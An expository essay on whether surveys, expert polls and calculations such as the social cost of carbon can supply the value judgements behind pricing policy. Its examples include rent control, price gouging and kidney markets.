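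Critics also warned that the toll would push traffic into other parts of the city. Cook and colleagues found in their first version that traffic within the Bronx had slowed by 2.5 per cent, but their later slides, with data up to June 2025, showed that it had sped up there as well. Someone who had turned against the toll because of the first estimate would have had to change their mind again a few months later.

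The 72 per cent difference in small food banks' favour shows that the auction did not leave them with less to give each client, though it would also have been reasonable in 2005 to fear that large food banks would outbid them. It doesn't show that small food banks would do well in an auction where they had to bid with their own money.

A policy is hardest to defend when research finds that it harms the people it was meant to help. Diamond and colleagues conclude that San Francisco's rent control law probably undermined its own goals in the long run by raising rents in the rest of the market. If a supporter wanted cheaper housing for the city's tenants in general, this finding counts against the law by her own standard, however much she cares about tenants. She could dispute the estimate of rents, which is the least certain of the economists' results. Or she could say that her real aim is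 for people to be able to stay in their homes, which the law did achieve. That aim is respectable but different, and she would need to explain to people still looking for a flat why it should come first.

She might also look for another way to protect tenants. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the government could insure them against large rent increases, instead of making landlords bear the cost. Landlords would then have less reason to sell or redevelop, and tenants could still afford to stay. But taxpayers would have to fund the insurance, and some supporters of rent control would think it wrong to make them cover increases that landlords chose to make.

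## Surveys of what people and economists think is right

Supporters and opponents of San Francisco's rent control disagree about values, and researchers can count how many people take each side. Every argument so far has needed a value premise that the science behind it didn't provide. Perhaps a survey could provide one. If nearly everybody in a country thinks a certain way of setting prices is wrong, social scientists can establish that fact as carefully as any other.

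### Snow shovels and lettuce

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports the best-known survey of this kind, conducted by telephone with randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. One question described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked to rate this as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, 82 per cent chose unfair or very unfair.

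The residents didn't object to every increase, as their answers to other questions show:

| What the firm does | Share who called it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raises the price of shovels after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Charges 30 cents more for a lettuce that cost it 30 cents more | 21% |
| Auctions the last popular doll before Christmas | 74% |
| Auctions the doll and gives the money to UNICEF | 21% |
| Charges $200 above the list price for a scarce car | 71% |
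| Ends a $200 discount on a scarce car | 42% |
| Cuts wages by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% |
| Raises wages by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain the pattern with a rule they call dual entitlement: customers are entitled to the usual price and the firm to its usual profit. A firm may therefore raise its price to protect its profit, but not to take advantage of a shortage. The rule has little to do with helping the poor. Seventy-five per cent of respondents found it acceptable for a landlord to pass on increased costs to a tenant with a fixed income, even though the tenant would have to move out.

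These answers help explain how firms behave. During a severe petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed petrol instead of raising prices, although no law required it to. Its internal documents show that its officers worried about looking unfair.

The answers are harder to use as a value premise. In both wage questions, workers lose 6 or 7 per cent of what their pay can buy, yet most people condemned one employer and accepted the other. A government that wanted to ban whatever the public finds unfair would have to decide which wording to trust. Views of fairness can also change as people get used to new terms. Kahneman and colleagues say the usual price serves as a standard "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and that terms which seem unfair at first may become the new standard. If so, a firm could make an unfair price fair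 by this measure if it charged that price for long enough.

Kahneman and colleagues call their approach purely descriptive. They explain that when they write "it is fair", they mean only that a substantial majority of the people they studied think so.

### Economists on price gouging

"Price gouging" usually means charging very high prices in an emergency. In May 2012, according to Econlib, the University of Chicago asked its panel of prominent economists about a Connecticut bill to ban "unconscionably excessive" prices during severe weather. Of the 40 panel members, 20 opposed the bill, 3 supported it, 6 were uncertain, and 11 had no opinion or didn't answer (Kent Clark Center, *Price Gouging*).

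One of the 20 was Richard Thaler, who had helped survey Canadians about snow shovels. He thought the law unnecessary because big firms already hold their prices down after a disaster, and possibly harmful because small traders with trucks help bring in supplies. This is consistent with his earlier work, since someone can recognize that people resent a price rise without wanting to ban it.

The economists' comments mix predictions with values. Judith Chevalier voted against the bill because of the "need to stimulate supply". Angus Deaton strongly supported it, writing that "efficiency is less important than distribution under such transitory conditions". Deaton didn't deny that a cap would be inefficient, so a better estimate of the inefficiency might not have changed his vote. Several others mainly objected that "unconscionably" was too vague, and they might have accepted a clearer law.

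The panel later considered a similar ban for companies with revenues above $1 billion. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* compares the panel's answers with the public's. Among those who expressed an opinion, 7 per cent of the economists and 80 per cent of the public supported the ban. Only 40 of the 100 members of the public surveyed had an opinion, so the 80 per cent is about 32 people, but the difference is still too large to be an accident of sampling. Some of the economists sympathized with the public's view. In a comment that the Kent Clark Center published, Darrell Duffie acknowledged the theorem that competitive markets are efficient, but still thought it morally right to limit how far sellers can raise their prices during a disaster.

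Agreement among economists that a price cap would reduce supplies is evidence that it would, though Econlib warns that panel members vary in how much they know outside their own fields. Economists' training does not give them similar authority on whether supply matters more than distribution during a storm. A poll of experts on the right discount rate has the same weakness where the rate depends on an ethical judgement.

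### Telling people about the trade-off

The public might agree with economists if it knew what they do. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022), in *Is the Price Right?*, tested this in 2021 with 7,612 people in the United States and Canada. Each person read two scenarios in which demand for a product had suddenly risen, one with a free price and one with a government cap, and chose which they would prefer in their own country. Some also read about each policy's consequences. For hand sanitiser without a cap, the price rose from $4 to $20 a bottle, which led a company to bring in stock from another region, so 80 per cent of customers could buy some. With a $4 cap, the company kept its stock where it was, and only 50 per cent could.

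The share of people who preferred the free price was 20.7 per cent when they weren't told the consequences and 43.5 per cent when they were. Many people's first answers therefore seem to have depended on a factual assumption, or on not having thought about supply. But most people still preferred the cap, including 54 per cent of those who read that it would leave half the customers without sanitiser.

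The story about a new drug presents a harder choice. With a free price of $1,000, 30 per cent of patients got the drug in the first year. Competitors then entered the market, the price fell to $300, and 80 per cent got it in the second year. With a cap of $200, 50 per cent got it in both years. Slightly more patients get the drug over the two years with the free price, but 20 more in every hundred go without it in the first year. Only a third of people chose the free price. Someone could understand these numbers and still think that a patient who is ill now shouldn't have to wait for the market to grow.

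Information doesn't always have this effect. Klofstad and Uscinski (2023), in *Expert opinions and negative externalities do not decrease support*, ran two experiments with about 2,000 people each, one in Florida and one across the United States. People overwhelmingly supported laws against price gouging whether or not they had read about the harm the laws might do, even when the information came from experts. But on environmental policy, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues found that educational videos narrowed the gap between the public and experts. Elias and his colleagues showed people two outcomes side by side, with exact numbers, which may be harder to ignore than a general warning. They also told people what each policy would do, whereas in real life people can doubt the forecast.

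In the published version of *Is the Price Right?* (2025), Elias, Lacetera and Macis conclude that a divide remains between the utilitarian views implied by standard economics and the "nonutilitarian values" of the public. It is doubtful that the public's values are nonutilitarian, because a utilitarian can also support a price cap. In *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (2025), Kominers and Dworczak define gouging as a competitive price so high that lowering it would increase total utility. They show that this can happen if buyers need money much more than sellers do.

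Suppose a snowed-in town has 100 shovels and can't get more. At $20, exactly 100 people want one, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $20 to $40, so they gain $10 each on average. If the town caps the price at $19, 105 people want a shovel and the sellers hold a lottery. Some shovels go to people who would pay less for them, so the winners' average willingness to pay falls from $30 to $29.50. But they pay $1 less, so their average gain rises to $10.50. In total, buyers gain $50 and sellers lose $100. The cap therefore increases total utility only if a dollar is worth more than twice as much to the buyers as to the sellers.

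The case for a cap is weaker if a high price would bring more shovels to town. Kominers and Dworczak expect gouging, as they define it, to be rare in markets that have had time to adjust, or when prices rise because costs have risen. They present their definition as free of any "non-economic" idea of fairness. But it still rests on a value judgment, that the best price is the one that produces the most utility, and they acknowledge that applying it requires comparing what money is worth to different people.

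### The willing buyer and the empty shelf

In Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that most moral criticism of gouging is mistaken. One of his main arguments, which Zwolinski (2009) calls the "nonworseness claim", applies well to Thaler's traders with trucks:

1. A woman in another town owns a truckload of shovels, and she would do nothing wrong by staying at home.
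2. If she drives to the snowed-in town and charges $40, everybody who buys a shovel is better off than if she had stayed at home.
3. If it is permissible not to deal with people at all, it can't be wrong to deal with them in a way that they agree to and that makes them better off.
4. Therefore she may charge $40.

Economists can support the second step by observing that people buy the shovels freely. The first and third steps are moral claims. Many people would reject the third after thinking about a driver who finds a man freezing by the road and offers him a lift in exchange for the man's house. The man is better off accepting, but the driver still seems to be doing something wrong.

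A defender of the argument could reply that the driver had no right to leave the man there, which makes this a failure of the first step. The philosopher Elizabeth Brake (2020) applies the same thought to gouging, arguing that it is wrong because it violates a duty to rescue people when rescuing them is easy. Her account treats corporations differently from individual entrepreneurs. The difference might matter because a chain with a full warehouse can often help easily, whereas the woman with the truck gives up a day and drives through a blizzard.

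The argument is also less convincing for the hardware store in the Canadian survey question, because the store was already selling shovels before the storm. Its customers were comparing $20 with the $15 they would have paid the day before. Buying at $20 leaves them better off than not buying a shovel, but worse off than buying one at the usual price. Sales records can't show which comparison is right.

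Jeremy Snyder (2009) objects to gouging for a different reason. He agrees that providing essential goods efficiently is important, but only as a means of giving people equitable access to enough of them for a minimally flourishing life. If the price of bottled water rises to $10 after a hurricane, people without $10 go thirsty, even though the buyers and the seller are all satisfied.

Zwolinski replies that we must compare market prices with the available alternatives, and that the ones Snyder proposes are less just. At the usual price, the first person in the queue might take six cases of water, and nobody would have much reason to drive in with more. This part of the dispute is largely factual. Researchers could compare how many poor households got water after similar hurricanes in states with and without laws against price gouging. If more got it in the states without such laws, Snyder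 would have a reason to favour free prices, or at least to oppose the laws. If fewer did, Zwolinski could still rely on the nonworseness claim, which doesn't depend on how many people get water.

Neither Snyder nor Zwolinski is simply describing what the public already thinks. Of 102 Canadians surveyed, 63 per cent said it was unfair for a grocer to charge 25 per cent more for scarce Red Delicious apples when other apples were plentiful. Snyder's argument doesn't explain their answer, because nobody needs a Red Delicious apple for a flourishing life, and Zwolinski's argument implies that the grocer did nothing wrong.

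### Paying for kidneys

About 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney when Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) published an earlier experiment in *Paying for Kidneys?*. The average wait was around four and a half years, and several thousand people die each year because they can't find a donor. Paying donors might save many of them, but it is illegal everywhere except Iran. Iran's regulated payments, with the minimum price described earlier, prove that a country can run such a system, but not that other countries ought to copy it.

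Elias and his colleagues asked 2,666 Americans to choose between the existing law and a system of paid kidney donation. The proposed systems varied in the amount paid ($30,000 or $100,000), the form of payment (cash or a noncash form such as tax credits or tuition vouchers), and who paid (a public agency or the patient who received the kidney). Each person considered one system and said whether they would support it at five numbers of transplants, from no increase to enough to meet the annual need.

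| Who pays the donor | Support with no extra transplants | Support if transplants meet the annual need |
|---|---|---|
| A public agency | 64% | 77% |
| The patient | 49% | 63% |

Support depended heavily on who paid, while the size and form of the payment made little difference. People were about as willing to support a system in which an agency paid and there were no extra transplants as one in which patients paid and there were about 19,000 more a year. Their main objection to patients paying was that kidneys would go to those who could afford them. If an agency paid, kidneys would go to patients according to urgency, medical match, time on the waiting list and similar rules. In effect, most people accepted paying for the supply of kidneys but were less willing to support allocating them by price.

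The averages conceal large differences between people. About 46 per cent supported payment at every number of transplants, 21 per cent opposed it at every number, and 18 per cent opposed it at first but changed their minds when the increase was large enough. A good forecast of the number of transplants could determine whether this last group supports payment, but it would not change the views of the firm opponents. Their opposition seems sincere. Elias and colleagues offered people an extra dollar if they would let the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that supports compensating donors, and only 21 per cent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43 per cent of everyone else.

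The argument from saving lives is powerful, but it assumes that paying for kidneys would increase the number of transplants, which this experiment did not test. Elias and his colleagues told people how many transplants there would be. They didn't find out how many Americans would sell a kidney, or whether people who now donate one to a stranger would stop.

The philosopher Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), gives several reasons for worrying about a market. The sellers may not understand what they are agreeing to, may be desperate, or may suffer serious harm, and the market may damage relations between people as equals. One could reply, as in Zwolinski's argument, that banning the sale doesn't make a desperate person richer and removes the option she thought was her best. Satz answers that a market also changes the position of people who don't want to sell. Once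 kidneys have a price, a moneylender can treat them as collateral, and a poor borrower who would rather keep both of hers may find it harder to get a loan. The nonworseness claim doesn't cover this borrower because she never takes part in a sale.

Much of Satz's case depends on facts about lenders, sellers and their health, so a well-designed system might answer it. For instance, long-term medical care would help reduce harm to sellers, and a waiting period before the operation would help reduce their ignorance. Society would still face the moral question of how much risk to let a poor person accept for $30,000.

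Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), separates worries about fairness from a worry about corruption. Even if nobody sold a kidney out of need, he argues, buying and selling kidneys might encourage us to see people as collections of spare parts. Paying sellers more doesn't answer this objection. Nobody thinks surgery is degrading because surgeons are paid for transplants, so an opponent of paying donors has to explain why money corrupts the donor's part and not the surgeon's. Sandel could say that the donor sells part of herself while the surgeon sells a skill, but nobody much minds people selling their hair, so the explanation probably also has to include what a kidney is and how losing one affects the donor.

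The survey results suggest that concerns about fairness influence more people than concerns about corruption do. If most opponents thought that any payment degraded the donor, it should have mattered less whether the patient or an agency paid. These results indicate how common each objection is, but a rare objection can still be correct.

### From approval to policy

Suppose a later survey found that 77 per cent of Americans supported payments by a public agency. The support would still be a fact about Americans. To get from it to a recommendation, we could fill in Hausman and McPherson's schema like this:

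1. The law ought to permit what most citizens support.
2. Most citizens support paying kidney donors through a public agency.
3. Therefore the law ought to permit it.

The first premise appeals to democratic authority, and there are good reasons to support it. People have to live under the laws and have a claim to an equal say in them, and officials who ignore public opinion may be serving themselves. But hardly anybody accepts the premise without limits. If 77 per cent of citizens wanted to take a kidney by force from every prisoner, the law still ought not to permit it. A second survey asking whether policy ought to follow surveys wouldn't justify the premise, because acting on a majority's "yes" would require the same premise again.

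A survey may also lack the authority of a vote. Congress banned payment for organs in 1984, and someone who believes in democracy might reasonably think the ban binding until Congress repeals it, whatever people say in surveys. Elected representatives, unlike survey respondents, have to debate a bill, fit it into a budget and answer for the results. Respondents may be better informed about the particular question, though. Elias and his colleagues gave their participants a long description of kidney donation, which most voters will never read.

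Survey results also depend on the question. A government that followed majority opinion would let donors receive $30,000 from an agency but might not let them receive it from a patient if the number of transplants stayed the same, and that policy would be coherent. On price surges, the majority favoured caps with or without the information about supply, but by 79 to 21 in one case and 57 to 43 in the other. Someone who thinks only informed opinion should count has to decide what people need to know, and a list that included shortages but left out the effect of high prices on the poor would bias the result.

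Wide agreement can still matter without an appeal to democracy. If moral intuitions are evidence about what is right, the shared judgement of many people who have thought about a case independently is better evidence than one person's. The Canadian answers are weaker evidence because they changed with the wording. Agreement also matters in practice, because a policy most people find repugnant may not survive the next election, however efficient it is.

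### Measuring satisfaction with life

A government could also ask people how their lives are going instead of which policies they approve of. In a typical survey, people answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers then look for the conditions and policies that go with higher scores.

Measuring satisfaction is an alternative to measuring willingness to pay, and it can give the opposite result. In the blanket example, the rich man bid 50 and the poor woman bid 20. Suppose having the blanket for the winter would raise his satisfaction from 8 to 8.1 and hers from 3 to 4. She would gain ten times as much as he would, and her lack of money wouldn't count against her. The method can also cover things that nobody buys, such as quiet streets or having friends nearby, without asking people to invent a price for them.

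Another problem with the method, besides the doubts about comparing people's scales, is that people adapt to their circumstances. A woman who has been poor all her life may have learned to expect little and so answer 7, while a banker who has just missed a promotion answers 5. A government that gave priority to the lowest scores would help the banker first. Most of us would conclude that the scores left something out, but only because we already had some idea of a good life that didn't come from the scores.

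The philosopher Anna Alexandrova examines this difficulty in detail in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017). She calls a sentence like "long commutes reduce wellbeing" a mixed claim, because researchers can test it but the definition of one of its terms, wellbeing, depends on a value judgement. Wellbeing might consist in being satisfied with one's life, in feeling good from hour to hour, or in having health, friends and useful work. A person can have one of these without another. The parents of a new baby, for example, may be exhausted and irritable all day and still be deeply satisfied with their lives. A researcher who wants to know whether cheaper childcare improves their wellbeing has to pick a measure, and in doing so takes a position on what is good for parents.

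A mixed claim already contains a value judgement, so it is not an exception to Hume's law, though it can look like one. Suppose a study measures wellbeing by satisfaction and finds that a congestion charge reduces it. It seems to follow that the charge is bad in at least one respect, but this depends on the choice to count satisfaction as wellbeing. Someone who thinks that satisfaction is a poor guide to a good life can accept all of the study's data and deny that they show a fall in wellbeing.

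Alexandrova argues that the science of wellbeing can still be objective if researchers state the value judgements in their measures openly, check whether people disagree about them, and consult the people the research affects. For a study of childcare, this would mean asking parents what matters in their lives before deciding what to measure. The parents might disagree with each other or with the taxpayers who would pay for the childcare, and somebody would then have to decide whose view of a good life to use in the questionnaire.

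## Studies that calculate what a price ought to be

Some economists calculate what a price ought to be, as well as predicting what it will do. To do this they must make value judgements and enter them as numbers, so anyone can change a number and see how the price changes. The best-known example is the price of emitting carbon dioxide.

The idea goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, who argued around 1920 for taxing activities that harm bystanders. The town with the brickworks did this when it charged for smoke. Somebody could support such a charge because it makes the surplus as large as possible, or because polluters ought to pay for the harm they do. Both premises lead to the same price, but they differ on who should receive the money. The recipient doesn't matter if the aim is to maximise the surplus, but if polluters owe a debt for the harm, they presumably owe it to the neighbours.

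### From a tonne of carbon to a sum of money

The smoke damage was a given number. For carbon dioxide, economists have to estimate it, and they call the result the social cost of carbon: the money value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, builds it in four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions to the year 2300, with probabilities attached.
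2. Use a climate model to turn the emissions into warming. Then add a little carbon dioxide in one year and see how much warmer each later year becomes.
3. Estimate the damage from that additional warming in money, including deaths, lost crops, energy bills and flooded coasts. The agency averages the results of three damage models.
4. Convert the damage in each future year into present money and add it all up.

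The first two steps are descriptive, even if uncertain. The third is mostly descriptive too, but it requires putting a money value on a death. It also omits much, including ocean acidification and most damage from extreme weather, because nobody has good enough data or models. These omissions count as zero in the total, so the agency thinks its estimates are probably too low.

The fourth step is discounting. If money earns 3 per cent a year, 100 dollars today becomes 103 next year, so an economist using that rate treats 103 dollars next year as worth 100 now. The choice of rate matters little over one year but a great deal over a century. At 1.4 per cent, 1,000 dollars of damage a hundred years from now counts as about 249 dollars today, compared with about 5 dollars at 5.5 per cent.

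### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually analyse the discount rate with a formula that derives from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, in 1928:

discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

- *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. It is a forecast.
- *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a given amount of wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future. It is an ethical judgement, with one exception described below.
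- *η* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if *η* is 2, it cuts it to a quarter. As Hammitt's argument implies, purchases alone don't reveal this number. When it also expresses how much a society should mind inequality, it is plainly ethical.

The 1.4 and 5.5 per cent come from a dispute between two economists. Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006 and recommended deep and early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, favoured a more gradual approach. In a passage that *Debating Climate Economics* quotes, he attributed Stern's "radical revision" to "an extreme assumption about discounting". Their numbers were roughly these:

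| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| *η* | 1 | 2 |
| *g* | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of $1,000 in a century | $249 | $5 |

Nordhaus's rate falls if growth slows. With growth of 1.5 per cent, his *δ* and *η* give a rate of 4.5 per cent, and the 1,000 dollars then counts as 12. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes the same long-term rate to him.

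Stern and Nordhaus disagree about both future growth and ethics, but the ethical disagreement, over *δ* and *η*, affects the result a lot more. If Stern had adopted Nordhaus's growth forecast of 2 per cent and kept his own *δ* and *η*, his rate would have been 2.1 per cent and the 1,000 dollars would have counted as 125. If he had kept his own forecast and adopted Nordhaus's *δ* and *η*, his rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the 1,000 dollars would have counted as 18.

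Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count people's wellbeing for less because they live later. At a *δ* of 1.5 per cent, the wellbeing of someone alive in a century counts for less than a quarter of ours, even if they are no richer than we are. Stern agreed with Ramsey, and his 0.1 per cent only allows for the chance that humanity dies out and leaves nobody to harm. EPA calculates that this rate implies a 91 per cent chance of humanity surviving the next hundred years. This is the exception mentioned above, since a probability of extinction is a forecast.

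One objection to a *δ* near zero is that if all later generations count equally and investments earn high returns, the present generation may have to save an unreasonable share of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. A higher *η* reduces the required saving because it gives less weight to the gains of the rich. It also lowers the social cost of carbon, provided that the future is richer. An egalitarian who wants a high *η* for the sake of the poor today may therefore recommend a low price for carbon.

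### Reading the rate off the market

Nordhaus and those who agree with him reply that people choose between money now and money later whenever they save or borrow, and that we can observe the rates at which they do it. On this view, an economist who chooses *δ* and *η* by her own moral judgment is imposing her ethics on everybody else. Economists call the use of observed rates the "descriptive" approach and the choice of *δ* and *η* on ethical grounds the "prescriptive" approach.

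Another argument rests on what else we could do with the money. Suppose somebody proposes spending 249 dollars today to prevent 1,000 dollars of damage in a century. If investments earn 5.5 per cent a year, we could put 5 dollars in a fund instead, and our descendants would have more than 1,000 dollars to repair the damage or spend as they liked. They would be no worse off, and we would have 244 dollars left. This is a good reason to reject the proposal, as long as somebody sets up the fund and nobody spends it for a hundred years. Otherwise, as with the compensation test, the losers could be compensated but aren't, and here they are people not yet born. EPA concedes that such a fund is not assured, but notes that societies do leave knowledge, roads and other capital to their descendants.

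The agency relied mainly on the descriptive approach. It looked at ten-year US government bonds, which are about as safe as an investment gets, and found average returns after inflation of between 1.55 and 2.80 per cent, depending on the period and the measure of expected inflation. It settled on three starting rates and then looked for values of *δ* and *η* that would reproduce them:

| Starting rate | *δ* | *η* | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 | In 2030 |
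|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 | $140 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 | $380 |

Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a charge equal to the harm from 2020 emissions would add about $1.10, $1.70 or $3.00 to the price of a gallon, depending on the discount rate. Regulators mostly use the estimate of harm per tonne as a shadow price that nobody pays. A rule that cuts emissions at a cost of $150 a tonne, and has no other effects, passes a cost-benefit test at the two lower discount rates and fails at the highest.

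The rates in the table are only starting points, because future growth is uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent. The 1,000 dollars counts as 370 in the first case and 8 in the second, for an average of 189. A constant rate of about 1.7 per cent would give the same answer, whereas the average rate of 3 per cent would give only 52. The longer the horizon, the more the average depends on the low-rate cases. This effect follows from arithmetic, not from an ethical judgment, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

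But the descriptive approach doesn't get rid of the value judgements. There are many observed rates. The same government bonds averaged 1.1 per cent over 2001–2020 and 0.2 per cent over 2011–2020, while people with credit-card debt pay far more. No market trades safe assets that last as long as the climate damage will. The nearest thing may be very long housing leases in Britain and Singapore, which economists have used to infer a rate of 2.6 per cent for payments a century away, but housing is a risky investment. An analyst who selects one of these rates needs a reason why it is the relevant one, beyond the fact that it was observed.

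A single interest rate also can't determine both *δ* and *η*. If growth is 1.5 per cent, a rate of 2 per cent fits a *δ* of 0.5 and an *η* of 1, but also a *δ* of 0.2 and an *η* of 1.2. The agency therefore also required the discount rate to decline over time in line with a statistical study of interest rates. The procedure is careful, but it gives a lower *η* when the target rate is lower, as the table shows. If bond yields fell, the analyst would conclude, without any new evidence about poor people, that an extra dollar makes less difference to a poor person than she had thought.

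A more basic problem is that savers are deciding about their own money, mostly for use in their own lifetimes or their children's. The people who will bear the damage in 2126 aren't in the market, and among those who are, the rich do most of the saving. A person may reasonably prefer a holiday this year to a better one in ten years, but it doesn't follow that she may reasonably prefer her own holiday to somebody else's harvest. The claim that governments ought to treat future people as today's savers treat their own future is a value premise. Some people accept it on democratic grounds, but it is no more scientific than Ramsey's view that all generations count equally. EPA makes a milder version of this point when it acknowledges the "normative dimensions" of choosing one rate over another.

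### Asking the experts

Specialists might be able to settle the discount rate if markets and logic cannot. In 2014, Drupp and colleagues sent a survey to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. About 180 answered each of the main questions. Their recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a median of 2 per cent. More than three-quarters would accept 2 per cent, and 92 per cent would be comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

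The economists agreed less about the ingredients. The most common answer for *δ* was zero, but the median was 0.5 per cent, the mean was 1.1, and one respondent said 8. The economists also said how much weight a government should put on justice towards future generations as opposed to forecast returns on financial assets. The median answer was 70 per cent for justice, and 80 per cent of them thought both were relevant. Those who put all the weight on financial returns tended to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who put it all on justice. Raising the rate from 1 to 3 per cent cuts the present value of the 1,000 dollars from 370 to 52.

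Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later put the same questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. They identified 46 philosophers with relevant publications. Twenty-nine took part, but only 11 were willing to name a discount rate. Their mean was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists', and all but one of the philosophers found 2 per cent acceptable. Eleven responses can't establish much, and the 18 participants who declined to name a rate may be more interesting. Several participants objected that no single formula can capture rights, duties and fairness.

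The agreement on the rate also hides a disagreement about its parts. Nesje and colleagues entered each group's median *δ* and *η* into an updated version of Nordhaus's model. The two middle rows below come from the Ramsey rule, using 1.6 per cent for growth, the median forecast among the economists:

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median *δ* | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median *η* | 1 | 1.25 |
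| Discount rate with growth of 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Discount rate with no growth | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 | $227 | $219 |

The philosophers care more than the economists about both the distant future and inequality, and these two differences cancel out as long as people in the future are richer. If growth stopped, the 1,000 dollars would count as 607 on the economists' numbers and 928 on the philosophers'. The consensus on 2 per cent therefore depends partly on a shared expectation of growth.

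The result also depends on how one averages the experts' answers. No philosopher held the median pair of values. When the researchers ran the model separately for each philosopher and took the median result, the social cost of carbon fell from $219 to $112. For the economists, it fell from $227 to $130. I think neither method is wrong, so a poll of experts does not by itself determine the price.

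One philosopher answered by suggesting an *η* of 1.5 for most purposes but zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change. This raises a problem for the whole calculation. The thought seems to be that if you break a richer neighbour's window, you owe the full cost of the window, even if the neighbour will hardly miss the money. Someone who sees emissions this way will reject the discount for growth altogether, whatever the growth rate.

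### Whose dollars count

The Ramsey rule makes a dollar count for less when its owner lives later and is richer, and by the same reasoning it should count for more when its owner is alive today and poorer. Analysts who apply this reasoning multiply each person's loss by an equity weight, a welfare weight based on income. They usually calculate it as the British Treasury does, by raising the ratio of two incomes to the power *η*.

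Suppose climate change costs $100 to a farmer who lives on $2,000 a year and $1,000 to an American who lives on $60,000. Without weights, the American's loss counts ten times as much as the farmer's. The American's income is 30 times the farmer's, so with an *η* of 1 the farmer's loss is multiplied by 30 and counts as $3,000, three times the American's. With the agency's central *η* of 1.24, it counts as about $6,800.

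The agency didn't do this. It added up the damage from all regions dollar for dollar, and used *η* only to compare one year with another. An economist in the survey by Drupp and colleagues complained that it "makes no sense" to give less weight to richer generations but not to richer people within a generation. That seems right as a point about consistency, though dropping both weights would be as consistent as adopting both. Another defence of the agency's method is that redistribution should be left to the income tax, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend, but no tax authority covers both the American and the farmer.

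Income also matters when analysts value deaths. They normally use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The name is misleading, because the figure is not what a person would accept in exchange for certain death. Suppose 10,000 people live beside a dangerous road, and a barrier would reduce each one's chance of dying this year from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. On average it would prevent one death. If each resident would pay $900 for it, together they would pay $9 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this town.

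In a town with a tenth of the income, residents might pay only $90 each, which makes the value $900,000. A $2 million barrier would then pass the test in the rich town and fail in the poor one, although it would prevent one death in either. An equity weight with an *η* of 1 would multiply the poor town's figure by ten and make the two equal. The analyst could also use one average value for everybody, as Cook and colleagues did when they valued every New York driver's hour at $40. Or she could leave the difference alone, reasoning that poor people may have more urgent uses for $2 million than a barrier. This argument is stronger than it sounds if the poor town is paying for the barrier itself, but much weaker if the danger comes from somebody else's emissions.

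### The American figure since 2025

The US government has changed how it calculates the social cost of carbon several times. Federal agencies began using the figure regularly in 2008, after an appeals court ruled that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". During President Trump's first term, agencies tried to count only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. According to Nesje and colleagues, the higher rate alone cut the figure to a seventh in the model the government used. The 2023 estimates again counted global damage and used lower rates.

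On 20 January 2025, President Trump issued an order that disbanded the group of agencies that had maintained a common estimate of the social cost of greenhouse gases and withdrew the group's guidance (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). In May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued detailed instructions in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and to consider only domestic effects unless the law demands more. He said that even agencies that must quantify emissions should not put a money value on them, because the uncertainties are "too great".

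Clark lists eight of these uncertainties. Most are factual, such as future population, economic growth and technology, and the first is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The last, which discount rate to use, is different in kind because better forecasts would narrow the range for *g* but not for *δ*. Uncertainty is also a weak reason for having no number. An official who leaves climate harm out of a rule's total dollar costs in effect counts it as zero, unless she weighs it separately in words, and none of the 2023 estimates was close to zero. The restriction to domestic effects is easier to defend because it rests openly on the value premise that American regulators should put Americans first. People who accept that premise would still need an estimate of the harm to Americans.

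In February 2026 the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. It estimates that ending those limits will save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in August by the research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that it will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Such estimates can differ because of their assumptions about fuel prices and car technology as well as carbon, so the gap doesn't prove a disagreement about values.

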